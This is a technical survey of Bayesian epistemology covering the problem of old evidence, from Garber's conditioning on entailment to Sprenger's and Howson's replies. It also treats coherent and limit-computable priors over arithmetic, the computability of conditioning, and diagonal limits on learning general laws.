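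Bayesians who treat omniscience as an ideal can regard the events of 1915 as the correction of an oversight. Pregel (2023) argues in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* that such oversights can be enormous. Aristarchus put the sun at the centre of the planets' motions eighteen centuries before Copernicus showed that this explains why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Pregel argues that if successful scientists are so far from the ideal, the ideal seems superfluous. Garber objects to judging logical ignorance more harshly than empirical ignorance. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

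### Garber's extra sentence

I. J. Good had suggested that someone who learns that H entails E should set P(E | H) to 1 and then adjust her other probabilities to restore coherence. Garber points out that this cannot help with Mercury, because P(E | H) is already 1 when E is certain. He wanted a physicist to be able to condition on the entailment itself, so the entailment had to start with a probability below 1.

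Garber compares Bayesian theory to a "hand-held calculator" for particular problems, into which a scientist enters only the sentences she needs. For Mercury, these are H, E, and "H entails E", written here as X. Each is an *atomic sentence*, meaning that its content is not analysed. The scientist must still give probability 1 to tautologies such as "X or not X", but the calculator contains none of the physics in H that she would need to work out whether X is true. Garber therefore requires omniscience only about tautologies. As in Hacking's repair, a bet against X no longer guarantees a loss.

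To connect X with entailment, Garber adds a condition:

P(H and E and X) = P(H and X).

Under this condition, anyone who becomes certain of both H and X must also be certain of E. He proves that even when the condition applies to every sentence of the form "A entails B", nearly all of those sentences can still have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

In Garber's numerical example, P(E) = 1, P(H) = 0.4 and P(X) = 0.4. These figures do not determine the probability that H and X are both true. The table shows his choice and two others that also fit these figures.

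| | Garber's example | H and X independent | H and X opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, X true | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| H true, X false | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| H false, X true | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| H false, X false | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| P(H) after learning X | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A physicist who learns X excludes the two rows where X is false. In Garber's example, the remaining rows have probability 0.30 with H true and 0.10 with H false, so her confidence in relativity rises from 40% to 0.30/0.40, or 75%. She was certain of E throughout and updated only by conditioning. Garber proves that, apart from a few special cases, for any starting values of P(H) and P(X) strictly between 0 and 1, there is a probability assignment on which learning X raises confidence in H.

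### Why the probability should rise

The other two columns satisfy Garber's conditions just as well, and in them learning X leaves relativity at 40% or lowers it to 25%. He has shown that the discovery can raise P(H), but not that it should. It does so exactly when

P(X | H) > P(X | not H).

In Garber's example these probabilities are 0.75 and about 0.17. He admits that he could not find an illuminating description of when to expect the inequality to hold. It would be strange, for instance, to expect it when H is an arbitrary hypothesis in biology and E is Kepler's laws. Whether it held for physicists in 1915 is a historical question. When Garber presented the paper, Glymour suggested that the facts about Einstein fit Garber's analysis.

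Van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, doubts that X means "H entails E". Garber's condition is too weak to establish this, since it would also hold if X meant "H and E". Once P(E) = 1, the condition holds whatever X means, even "Einstein plays the violin", because adding a sentence with probability 1 to "H and X" cannot change the probability.

Van Fraassen then considers a stronger condition, under which someone must be certain that A entails B if "A and not B" has probability 0 in every state of belief she could reach by updating. This brings the problem back for Mercury. "H and not E" has probability 0, and conditioning never raises a probability of 0, so X must already have probability 1. But the stronger condition is hard to accept, because it would require anyone who is certain about Mercury's orbit to be certain that every theory entails it, including Darwin's. Garber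 had rejected a very similar rule for this reason. Van Fraassen's first objection is harder to answer, because Garber cannot simply add every rule that entailment obeys, such as the rule that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. As Garber notes, each added rule leaves less room for uncertainty and brings the reasoner closer to omniscience.

Richard Jeffrey tried to show why the probability should rise. Let Y be the sentence "H entails that E is false". Since E is certain, H and Y cannot both be true. Jeffrey assumes that X and Y exclude each other, and that learning merely that one of them is true would not lower P(H). Suppose P(H) = 0.3, P(X) = 0.4 and P(Y) = 0.2. Then "X or Y" has probability 0.6, and the probability of H given "X or Y" is at least 0.3, so the probability that H and "X or Y" are both true is at least 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Since H and Y cannot both be true, this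 is also the probability that H and X are both true, so P(H | X) is at least 0.18/0.4, or 45%. Relativity becomes more probable because the calculation might have given the wrong answer for Mercury and did not.

Pregel reports that Jeffrey's account has the awkward consequence that P(H) cannot be above 1/2. Such a limit arises when X and Y are equally probable. H is false whenever Y is true, so its probability given "X or Y" is at most 1/2, and by Jeffrey's assumption P(H) can be no higher. John Earman instead assumed that H is more probable if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor its negation. This also produces a rise, but it is close to assuming the result.

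Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, relax the requirement of strict entailment and ask whether H adequately explains E and whether its best rival does. Suppose a physicist would give H 60% if only H explains E, 40% if both do, 30% if neither does and 10% if only the rival does. However likely she considers each case, her probability for H is at least 40% if it explains E and at most 30% if it does not, so learning that H explains E must raise her probability for H. Their general conditions are comparisons of this kind, which seem reasonable but already assume much of the idea that explaining a known fact counts in a theory's favour. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that this solution and a related one by Jan Sprenger are either unsound or under-motivated.

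Another question is whether E or X confirmed the theory. Garber thinks the discovery of X, not E itself, raised confidence in 1915. Yet X supports relativity only because E is true. If astronomers had known that Mercury's perihelion did *not* move in this way, learning X would have refuted the theory. And X may never raise the confidence of a student who learns relativity and its prediction for Mercury in the same lecture, though Mercury is evidence for her too. Glymour agrees with Garber that the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence matters. But he denies that the connection is simply entailment, and he thinks its nature is more important than the resulting change in anyone's degree of belief.

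### Probabilities from before the evidence

Other Bayesians set aside the scientist's actual probabilities and ask how much E would support H if she did not already know E. In *Putting on the Garber Style? Better Not*, Howson (2017) argues that solutions like Garber's cannot work and that classical Bayesian theory has a straightforward solution. Pregel describes Howson's approach as removing E from the background knowledge and then measuring how much adding it back would raise P(H). This explains why Mercury's orbit still supports relativity today, without requiring anyone to be uncertain about logic.

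It is often unclear what the earlier probabilities should be. After three tosses of a coin, one can use the result's probability before the tosses, but Glymour points out that Mercury's perihelion has no such natural starting point. Le Verrier's calculation and Simon Newcomb's, around 1890, used only the first terms of an infinite series, and neither man proved that the series converges. Astronomers could not rule out that the whole anomaly was a mathematical mistake until 1912, when Eric Doolittle got nearly the same value as Newcomb by a different method. Their doubts about E were thus partly doubts about logic. Van Fraassen adds that if nobody had noticed the anomaly by 1915, astronomy would have developed differently, and no one can say what physicists would then have thought of Einstein. Pregel raises similar questions about experiments that scientists conducted only because they knew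 E.

Sprenger's 2015 solution combines this approach with Garber's. He uses the probabilities of a scientist who knows neither E nor X, and assumes that H and X together guarantee E. Suppose she gives H a probability of 20% and X 40%, treats them as independent, and gives E 10% unless H and X are both true. If she learns E, her confidence in relativity rises to about 53%, and if she then learns X, it rises to about 71%. The second rise occurs because learning X rules out the possibility that relativity is true but does not entail E, in which case Mercury's behaviour would have had a probability of only 10%.

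Pregel calls Sprenger's proposal "an elegant solution to the wrong problem", because physicists in 1915 already knew E. One might answer that those physicists were in the position of Sprenger's scientist after she has learned E. Pregel replies that the original problem then returns, since learning X cannot change P(H). But that is true only of someone who is already certain of X, which Sprenger does not assume. The scientist in the example is already certain of E when her probability for H rises from 53% to 71%. The remaining difficulty is to show that any real physicist had probabilities like hers.

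Another reply is to imagine that every hypothesis was available from the beginning, so that all of them face all the evidence. But someone could then write the known facts into a new theory and claim credit for predicting them. The Alignment Forum's *Problem of Old Evidence* describes Marcus Hutter's answer, which is to give short theories higher priors. General relativity is too concise for Einstein to have hidden facts about Mercury in it. Favoring short theories distinguishes his theory from one rigged to fit, but it does not explain his progress in 1915, because a reasoner who compares every theory with all the evidence must already know what each theory entails.

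In an appendix, *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) argues that Bayesian analysis never had a problem with old evidence, and that the apparent problem came from a misunderstanding by Glymour. It warns only that people who fit a theory to known facts may overestimate how probable the theory makes those facts.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) discusses a similar dispute about the origin of life. According to one argument, our existence cannot be evidence for any hypothesis, because we already know that we exist and so every hypothesis gives that fact probability 1. The paper rejects this with the example that our existence is evidence against the hypothesis that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. Anyone certain that we exist presumably gives that hypothesis a probability of about zero already, so conditioning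 on our existence again would change almost nothing, but the probability is so low because we exist.

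## A probability for every sentence of arithmetic

Garber's physicist needs probabilities for only a few sentences at a time, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted far more. In a series of papers that began in 1956, he made two demands on an *inductive logic*, a system that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. The language should be rich enough to express all of empirical science. The probabilities should also be accessible, because Putnam saw an inductive logic as the design for a machine that learns from data.

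Mercier and colleagues make both demands precise. Science uses mathematics, so the language must contain at least the language of arithmetic. The probabilities should ideally be computable or, if they cannot be, as easy to define as possible.

No computable prior can be coherent and also give every theorem of PA probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. If one did, an algorithm could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by checking whether each probability is above one half, but the two sets are computably inseparable. The proof does not use the addition rule, and it does not need probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. An assignment that kept all theorems above 0.9 and all refutable sentences below 0.1 would allow the same separation, so it cannot be computable either.

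One way to avoid this problem is to use a less expressive language. Besides Presburger arithmetic, Imamura mentions the theory of real closed fields, which covers the addition, multiplication and order of the real numbers. This theory proves or disproves every sentence in its language, so it has exactly one coherent prior, and an algorithm can compute it. But the language cannot define the set of whole numbers, so it cannot describe programs or proofs.

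### Worlds with extra numbers

A coherent prior can also be pictured as uncertainty about which world is real. A *model* of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. Yuan states a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that an assignment P is coherent relative to PA exactly when there is a probability distribution over the models of PA such that P(A) is the chance that A is true in a randomly chosen model.

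The standard model of PA contains only the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Other models also contain elements larger than every ordinary number. In some of them the sentence "PA is inconsistent" is true, because one of the extra elements counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction, although no ordinary number does. A coherent reasoner may be unsure whether this sentence is true of the actual natural numbers, but she must be certain of every theorem of PA, since theorems hold in every model.

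In 1964 Gaifman introduced a condition that removes the extra elements from consideration:

P(some number has property F) = lim P(F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n)), as n grows.

Let F(n) mean "n is the code of a proof of a contradiction in PA". If PA is consistent, it refutes F(n) by calculation for every natural number n, so the right-hand side is 0. The Gaifman condition then requires probability 0 for "PA is inconsistent", whereas a reasoner who is only coherent may give it 50%.

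The condition is appealing because it makes a general law exactly as probable as all its instances taken together. Mercier and colleagues point out that this is natural for anyone who thinks of inquiry as going through an endless list of individuals, such as the first swan, the second swan and so on.

### Probability turns into truth

For arithmetic the condition is far too strong. Mercier and colleagues prove that if P is coherent relative to PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then P gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof goes from simpler sentences to more complicated ones:

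1. PA proves or refutes any fact that a finite calculation can check, such as "97 is prime". The probability of such a fact is therefore 1 or 0.
2. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each of its instances has probability 1, and so does any finite number of them together. By the Gaifman condition the whole conjecture has probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes it, so it has probability 0.
3. The twin prime conjecture says that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n. By the reasoning in step 2, the claim about each single n has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If all of them are true, the limit is 1. If one is false, the probability falls to 0 at that n and stays there.
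4. Every other sentence of arithmetic adds further layers of "for all" and "there is", and the same argument handles each layer.

(The paper prints the second condition of this theorem with a product where it means a sum. As printed, the condition would give every sentence probability 1.)

The resulting reasoner is certain about every question in arithmetic, including those that PA leaves open. Her probabilities are not computable, limit-computable, or even definable in arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use it to construct a self-referential sentence that would be true if and only if it was not true. A formula that defined P would pick out the true sentences as those with probability 1, so P is not definable. Taking limits of limits, any finite number of times, cannot produce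 P either, because everything obtained that way is definable.

Mercier and colleagues argue that one cannot keep the standard numbers without also imposing the Gaifman condition. Their conclusion holds for arithmetic, but their more general claim, that the condition follows from coherence whenever every world under consideration has the same numbers, is false. Their proof relies on a lemma that Gaifman and Marc Snir had established only for assignments that already satisfy the condition. As a counterexample, someone can be certain that an endless series of tosses will contain a head and yet, for every n, give probability 0 to a head among the first n tosses. Any finite number of these opinions are true together in some world, so they do not break the addition rule. In arithmetic, if all worlds share the standard numbers, every arithmetical truth holds in all of them, so a reasoner who must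 be certain of whatever holds in all worlds faces Tarski's problem again.

### Keeping arithmetic in the background

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accepted that no such assignment is definable. Rudolf Carnap, who started the programme of assigning probabilities to formal sentences, had used a language with names and simple properties but without "all" or "some". Gaifman and Snir used the full language of arithmetic and added empirical terms, such as "toss n lands heads". In their system, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, so the uncertainty concerns only the empirical terms.

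They prove that the values of P on finite combinations of simple empirical sentences determine all its other values. For a fair coin, it is enough to say that each particular run of n tosses has probability 1/2^n. They therefore call a prior computable if an algorithm can compute its values on these combinations. By this standard, most priors that statisticians use are computable.

In return they get strong results about learning. Suppose the reasoner keeps testing sentences, and the tests would eventually distinguish any two worlds. Then her probability for any hypothesis in the language approaches 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of worlds to which she initially gave probability 0. Two reasoners who initially give probability 0 to the same sets of worlds will also come to agree. Gaifman and Snir call these results "inner answers" because the reasoner's own prior determines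 which exceptions are negligible.

The exceptions include some consistent hypotheses. One, which can be stated in a single sentence, is that toss n lands heads exactly when the nth sentence of arithmetic is true. If a definable prior gave this hypothesis positive probability, one could condition on it and use the probability of heads on the matching toss to tell whether any given arithmetical sentence is true. That would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Every definable prior therefore gives the hypothesis probability 0, and no run of tosses can raise it.

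Gaifman and Snir call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives probability 0 to consistent sentences, and they show that reducing dogmatism requires more complex priors. They adapt a diagonal argument of Putnam's to prove that for any computable prior, another computable prior gives probability 1 to some sentence to which the first gives probability 0. So no computable prior gives positive probability to every sentence that has positive probability under some computable prior, but a limit-computable prior can.

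Mercier and colleagues object that this approach defeats the purpose of having a rich language. The definable part of the prior covers only sentences that contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers. One could extend it to arithmetical sentences with a limited number of layers of "for all" and "there is". But to keep it computable, one would have to exclude every sentence that involves an unlimited search, which would rule out even Goldbach's conjecture.

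In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues extend the approach to higher-order logic, which can also generalise about properties and functions. When the probabilities of some sentences are already given, they propose starting from a prior over all sentences. Of the assignments that fit the given probabilities, they choose the one closest to the prior, as measured by relative entropy.

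Hutter and colleagues want a prior under which evidence can support universal laws, so such laws cannot start at probability 0. The strongest version of this requirement gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some model. This is incompatible with the Gaifman condition. For example, "PA is inconsistent" is true in some models of PA but must have probability 0 under the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and weaken the other requirement, so that only sentences true in some "nameable" model must have positive probability. A model is nameable in this sense if any two different functions that the language can name give different results for some argument that the language can also name.

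They prove that priors of this kind exist and learn in the limit. One can be built by listing the sentences that have a nameable model, picking such a model for each, and giving the first model a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. No algorithm can make this list, because none can determine which sentences have such a model. If the prior gives PA probability 1 and the only names for numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, it again gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

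### A prior that one can approach but not compute

Mercier and colleagues instead drop the Gaifman condition, along with the assumption that all worlds share the standard numbers. They require only that P be coherent relative to what PA proves. A definable prior then exists. Its construction, which is due to Adolf Lindenbaum and which Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 how to carry out within arithmetic, runs as follows:

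1. Put all the sentences of the language in a list, and begin by accepting the theorems of PA.
2. Take the next sentence on the list. If the sentences accepted so far do not refute it, accept it. If they do, accept its negation.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The accepted sentences never contradict one another, and they include either A or not-A for every sentence A. Logicians call such a set a *completion* of PA. Giving probability 1 to the accepted sentences and 0 to the others produces a coherent prior.

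No algorithm can carry out step 2, because failing to find a refutation does not prove that there is none. But an algorithm can guess, by accepting each sentence until its search finds a refutation and then switching to the negation. The guess about the first sentence changes at most once. That change may force the algorithm to reconsider the second sentence, and so on, but its guesses about the first k sentences change at most 2^k − 1 times in total. The prior is therefore limit-computable.

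The construction can also make the reasoner certain of something false. If "PA is inconsistent" is first on the list, the construction accepts it, because a consistent PA cannot refute it. The resulting probabilities are still coherent.

Since every probability is 0 or 1, conditioning changes nothing. Mercier and colleagues solve this by mixing priors. One completion might begin with "the first ball is red" and another with "the first ball is not red". With half the weight on each, the reasoner starts with a 50% probability that the ball is red and can learn from looking at it. The same method works for a sentence that PA leaves open, such as "PA is consistent", if one completion begins with the sentence and the other with its negation. The method cannot produce doubt about a theorem, however long the proof.

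### Why nothing better is possible

Mercier and colleagues then prove that no coherent prior over PA is computable, by a different route from the cut at one half. They assume that an algorithm computes such a prior and use it to build a completion of PA:

1. Start with a tautology C, which has probability 1.
2. Take the next sentence A on the list. The probabilities of "C and A" and "C and not A" add up to P(C), which is positive, so at least one of them is positive too.
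3. Compute both with greater and greater accuracy until one of them is definitely above 0, for example because its estimate is 0.003 with an error of at most 0.001. This must eventually happen.
4. Replace C with that combination, and go back to step 2.

PA never refutes C, because a refutable sentence has probability 0. The choices therefore form a completion of PA, and an algorithm makes all of them. But a computable completion would separate all theorems of PA from all refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do.

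The proof that cuts at one half is shorter, but this one shows how much a coherent prior contains. Anyone who could compute such a prior could also choose an answer to every open question of arithmetic without contradicting herself.

Computing lower bounds that converge to each sentence's probability is no easier than computing the probabilities themselves. A lower bound of 0.3 on the probability of "not A" gives an upper bound of 0.7 on the probability of A, so an algorithm that produced such lower bounds for every sentence would make the whole prior computable.

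Limit-computability is thus the best possible result on the logicians' usual scale of definability, where it is the next level above computability. A finer scale leaves some room for improvement, because Taylor's result about consistent guessing implies that a device too weak to solve the halting problem could still compute a coherent prior, though no algorithm could do what that device does.

### Drawing sentences at random

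A prior with only one or a few completions poorly describes someone who thinks some theories more plausible than others. In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski proposed a more natural prior. He wanted a logical counterpart to Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives more weight to data that short programs can produce. One could apply Solomonoff's prior directly by letting the nth binary digit of a sequence stand for the truth of the nth sentence. But that prior doesn't account for the logical relations between sentences, so a reasoner who accepted A would still give some probability to not-A.

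Demski instead builds a theory at random:

1. A simple random grammar produces a sentence, with short sentences more likely than long ones. In a version that Jeremy Hahn describes, a sentence's weight halves with each additional symbol.
2. If the sentence contradicts those already in the theory, throw it away. Otherwise add it.
3. Repeat forever.

P(A) is the probability that A eventually enters the theory. Suppose the grammar can produce only three sentences: A, with probability 1/2, and "not A" and "B and not A", with probability 1/4 each. The first sentence produced either adds A to the theory or rules it out, so P(A) is 1/2, the probability that A comes first.

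Demski proves that P is coherent. The process is certain to draw every provable sentence eventually, and it never rejects one, because a provable sentence cannot contradict a consistent theory. It never adds a refutable sentence. Once it has added "A or B", it cannot add both "not A" and "not B", so it eventually adds at least one of A and B. The addition rule follows. The same reasoning applies if the process starts from a set of axioms, such as those of PA.

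Every consistent sentence has positive probability, because it might be the first one drawn. Demski's prior therefore meets the strong requirement that Hutter and colleagues had to weaken, but it violates the Gaifman condition. If the process starts from PA, it might draw "PA is inconsistent" first and would then have to keep it. So the probability of "no number is the code of a proof of a contradiction" stays below 1, although each of its instances has probability 1. Demski acknowledges that seeing more and more instances of a generalisation need not bring its probability close to 1.

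Step 2 requires knowing whether a set of sentences is consistent. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* notes that the true version of the prior needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether a program halts. Demski gives an algorithm that works without one. It adds sentences to a theory one draw at a time, spends t steps after each draw looking for a contradiction, and removes the last sentence if it finds one. Once the theory contains A or "not A", the algorithm records which one, increases t and starts again with an empty theory. Undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows, so the share of runs that end with A approaches P(A).

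*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* varies the scheme by drawing whole programs that print lists of sentences. Sam Eisenstat changed the prior to suit a reasoner who updates on proofs.

### What a guess is worth before it settles

Limit-computable priors therefore exist, and some look sensible, but they are hard to use at any particular time. Suppose a bettor wants a price for "the 10^100th digit of pi is 7". Under Lindenbaum's construction, if this sentence comes before the claims about the other nine values, the algorithm's guess is 1 until a calculation refutes the sentence and 0 afterwards, so it is never 10%.

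Demski's algorithm may do better. At some stage, its search may be long enough to establish that the digit has only one value, but too short to calculate it. Each of the ten claims would then get a probability of about 10% if the grammar produces them equally often. Demski suggests more generally that the probability of a theorem the algorithm cannot yet prove will depend on how well the theorem fits the evidence, as with any unproved sentence. He adds that he cannot make this precise without further assumptions about how the approximation works.

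Convergence of the guesses does not supply those assumptions. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) objects that coherence in the limit does not constrain any single approximation. Another algorithm could give every sentence a probability of 0.37 for the first 10^100 steps, then run Demski's procedure and approach the same prior. Any reason to prefer Demski's early guesses must therefore concern the guesses themselves.

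Mercier and colleagues add that we don't even know whether the current guess is too high or too low. They also consider conditional probabilities, since a scientist mainly needs to know what her evidence supports. A conditional probability is a ratio of two limit-computable numbers, so it is limit-computable too, with the same lack of guarantees.

An assignment can be computable if it respects less logic. One such assignment treats every sentence not built with "and", "or", "not" or "if" as the toss of a separate fair coin, and works out the rest by truth tables. It respects all tautologies, and a reasoner who uses it and learns both A and "if A then B" becomes certain of B. But the assignment also gives 25% to "the digit is 7 and the digit is 3". Mercier and colleagues think that ignoring so much of how sentences are related removes the reason for using a logical language. They hope for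 something in between, perhaps with impossible worlds, and suggest requiring only that someone who has learned A and "if A then B" can conclude B. The coin-toss assignment already meets that requirement, so a useful middle ground needs a stronger one.

### When the prior is computable and the update is not

Updating the prior on evidence can also be an obstacle. If an algorithm can compute P(H and E) and P(E), and P(E) is positive, it can also compute their ratio. But an exact measurement of a continuous quantity, such as a length, usually has probability 0, and the ratio is then 0/0. Andrey Kolmogorov's general definition of conditional probability covers these cases but gives no method of calculation. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) proves that no general method exists. This result matters for *probabilistic programming*, where a user writes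 a program that generates random data and wants the computer to infer causes from data.

A simple example shows one difficulty. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they pick a number between 0 and 1 uniformly. If it lands tails, they pick from a list of all the fractions in that range, where each fraction has a smaller chance than the one before it. Given the number, the probability of tails is 1 if the number is a fraction and 0 if it is irrational. But no finite number of decimal places can settle whether the number is a fraction.

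One might blame this on the sudden jumps between 0 and 1, so Ackerman and colleagues construct a second example without them:

1. Pick a program at random from a numbered list. Program 0 has a chance of 1/2, program 1 a chance of 1/4, and so on.
2. Produce the binary digits of a number X one by one. For digit k, run the program for k steps. If it halts at exactly step k, use a biased coin that gives 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Otherwise use a fair coin.

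Each digit takes a finite amount of work, so a computer can generate the program and X together. Suppose someone sees X and wants to know which program was generated with it. She compares program a, which she knows halts at step 5, with program b, about which she knows nothing. If digit 5 of X is 0, program a made that digit 4/3 times as likely as a fair coin would have. The factor for b is 1 if b never halts, and 4/3 or 2/3 if it does, depending on the digit at the step where it halts. After she divides out the programs' prior odds, the odds of b against a are therefore 3/4 if b never halts, and 1 or 1/2 if it does. An algorithm that computed the odds to within 1/10 would solve the halting problem.

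Ackerman and colleagues also give a version in which the conditional probabilities vary smoothly with the observed number but are still uncomputable. So no single algorithm can condition on exact values of continuous quantities for every computable joint distribution.

This does not affect most practical cases. Conditioning is computable when the observation takes separate values that each have positive probability, or when an algorithm can compute the probability density of the observation under each hypothesis. It is also computable if the measurement includes independent random error with a bounded, computable density. In the example, such an error would blur the later digits of X, so a program that halts after a trillion steps would be practically indistinguishable from one that never halts. Real instruments always have some error, though a modeller must still describe it correctly.

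An update can be computable and still take too long to carry out. Cryptographers rely on *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but, they believe, very hard to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random string of 1,000 binary digits and announces only the result of applying such a function to it. There are finitely many strings and the prior is uniform, so a computer could in principle find the conditional distribution by trying every string. But if the function really is one-way, no fast algorithm can even draw a sample from that distribution.

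## Learning a general law from its instances

Someone who tests one even number after another, and always finds two primes that add up to it, will probably become more confident of Goldbach's conjecture. Bayesian conditioning can produce the same growth in confidence, but only from a suitable prior. One unsuitable prior leads to Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, under which the next trial succeeds with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) if k of the first n trials succeeded. After 98 successes in a row, the next success has a probability of 99%. But before any trials, the probability that the first n all succeed is only 1/(n + 1). This shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the law "every trial succeeds" has probability 0, and conditioning can never raise it.

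The remedy is to give the law some probability from the beginning. Suppose a reasoner divides her probability equally between the law and Laplace's formula. After n successes, her probability for the law is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 98 successes, she is 99% sure of it. To learn every law that an algorithm can generate, she would have to give each one a positive prior probability. Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable prior does this.

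### A sequence that defeats the rule

Take any algorithm that looks at the digits so far in a sequence of 0s and 1s and computes a probability that the next digit is 1. Putnam's construction uses this algorithm to produce a sequence of its own. Whenever the algorithm gives 1 a probability of at least 1/2, the next digit is 0. Otherwise the next digit is 1. With Laplace's formula as the algorithm, the sequence begins as follows:

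| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next digit | Probability the formula gave that digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 |

The digits simply alternate, yet the formula never gives the correct next digit more than 50%. It gives these six digits together a probability of 1/140. Whatever the algorithm, each new digit at least halves the probability of the sequence so far, so the whole sequence has probability 0. (If the algorithm's probabilities are known only approximately, one can compare the approximations with 1/2. The correct digit then gets at most, say, 51%, and the result is the same.)

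Adding the missing law to the prior does not help for long, because any repaired prior is still an algorithm and the construction applies to it again. For example, a reasoner might divide her probability equally between "the digits alternate, starting with 0" and Laplace's formula. She then gives a first digit of 1 a probability of only 1/4, so the new sequence starts with 1, which refutes the alternating law, and continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

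Putnam aimed this argument at Carnap's inductive logic. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), it reveals a fundamental conflict between the demand that a universal method of prediction be able to learn every pattern an algorithm can produce and the demand that the method itself be an algorithm.

### Certainty about laws, and its price

The reasoner in Putnam's argument has to wait for data. In arithmetic, a coherent reasoner is certain of every true instance of Goldbach's conjecture from the start, so checking instances can only matter to a reasoner who is still working out which instances are true. One such reasoner is an algorithm that keeps revising its probabilities for sentences as it checks more cases and finds more proofs. If each probability approaches a limit, the limit should ideally be 1 for every true Π1 sentence, since every case the algorithm checks will confirm the sentence.

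Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this hope at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Their result, which MIRI's *New report* announced in December 2014, is that meeting it, together with "some plausible coherence properties", forces arbitrarily low limits on some short true Π2 sentences. Four requirements are enough to produce the conflict:

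1. The limiting probabilities are limit-computable.
2. Every true Π1 sentence has a limit of 1.
3. If PA proves that two sentences exclude each other, and one has a limit of 1, the other has a limit of 0.
4. Every true Π2 sentence has a limit above some fixed level, such as 1%.

An example of a Π2 sentence is "this program answers every request", which means that for every request n there is a step m at which the program answers it. Suppose the sentence is false because the program never answers request 7. Then "at every step, request 7 is still unanswered" is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability has limit 1 by the second requirement. By the third requirement, the probability of "this program answers every request" then has limit 0. The same argument applies to every other false Π2 sentence.

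If the probability of every true Π2 sentence stayed above 1%, an algorithm could guess "true" whenever a sentence's current probability was above 0.5%, and "false" otherwise. Its guesses would eventually settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence, which is impossible for any algorithm.

A trick much like Putnam's also produces a true sentence that the reasoner will disbelieve. Let H be a program that has access to its own text and to the reasoner's algorithm. When H receives request n, it runs that algorithm from stage n onwards until the probability of "H answers every request" is below 1/n, and then it answers.

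Suppose H never answered request 100. The probability of "H answers every request" would then stay at 1% or more from stage 100 onwards. But "request 100 is never answered" would be a true Π1 sentence, so the probability of "H answers every request" would have to approach 0, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to every other request, so H answers them all. It can do so only if the probability of "H answers every request" keeps falling below 1/n for larger and larger n. A reasoner who meets the first three requirements therefore gives this true sentence a probability whose limit is 0.

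### What a coherent reasoner has to doubt

The third requirement is much weaker than coherence relative to PA. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if the limits are fully coherent and limit-computable, they cannot assign probability 1 to every true law. This result doesn't need an assumption about Π2 sentences. Some true Π1 sentence must have a limiting probability below 1, and the following argument shows that it can be far below.

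A hundred sentences can be written so that they refer to the reasoner's probabilities for those same sentences. Because the probabilities converge, there is a first stage N after which none of them ever moves more than 0.001 from its value at stage N. Sentence i is the claim that sentence i has the lowest probability of the hundred at stage N, with ties going to the smaller number. Exactly one of the sentences is true. Suppose it is sentence 58.

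1. Let L be the claim that none of the hundred probabilities ever moves more than 0.001 from its value at stage N, with the actual number written in place of N. L is a true Π1 sentence.
2. PA can verify by calculation that no earlier stage qualifies, and that sentence 58 had the lowest probability at stage N. So PA proves that L implies sentence 58.
3. By coherence, the limit for sentence 58 is at least as high as the limit for L.
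4. The hundred sentences exclude one another, so their limits add up to at most 1 and the lowest is at most 1%. Sentence 58 was lowest at stage N, and no probability moved by more than 0.001 afterwards, so its limit is at most 1.2%.

The limit for L is therefore at most 1.2%, although L is true and every case the reasoner checks will confirm it. With more sentences and a smaller margin, this bound can be made as close to 0 as one likes.

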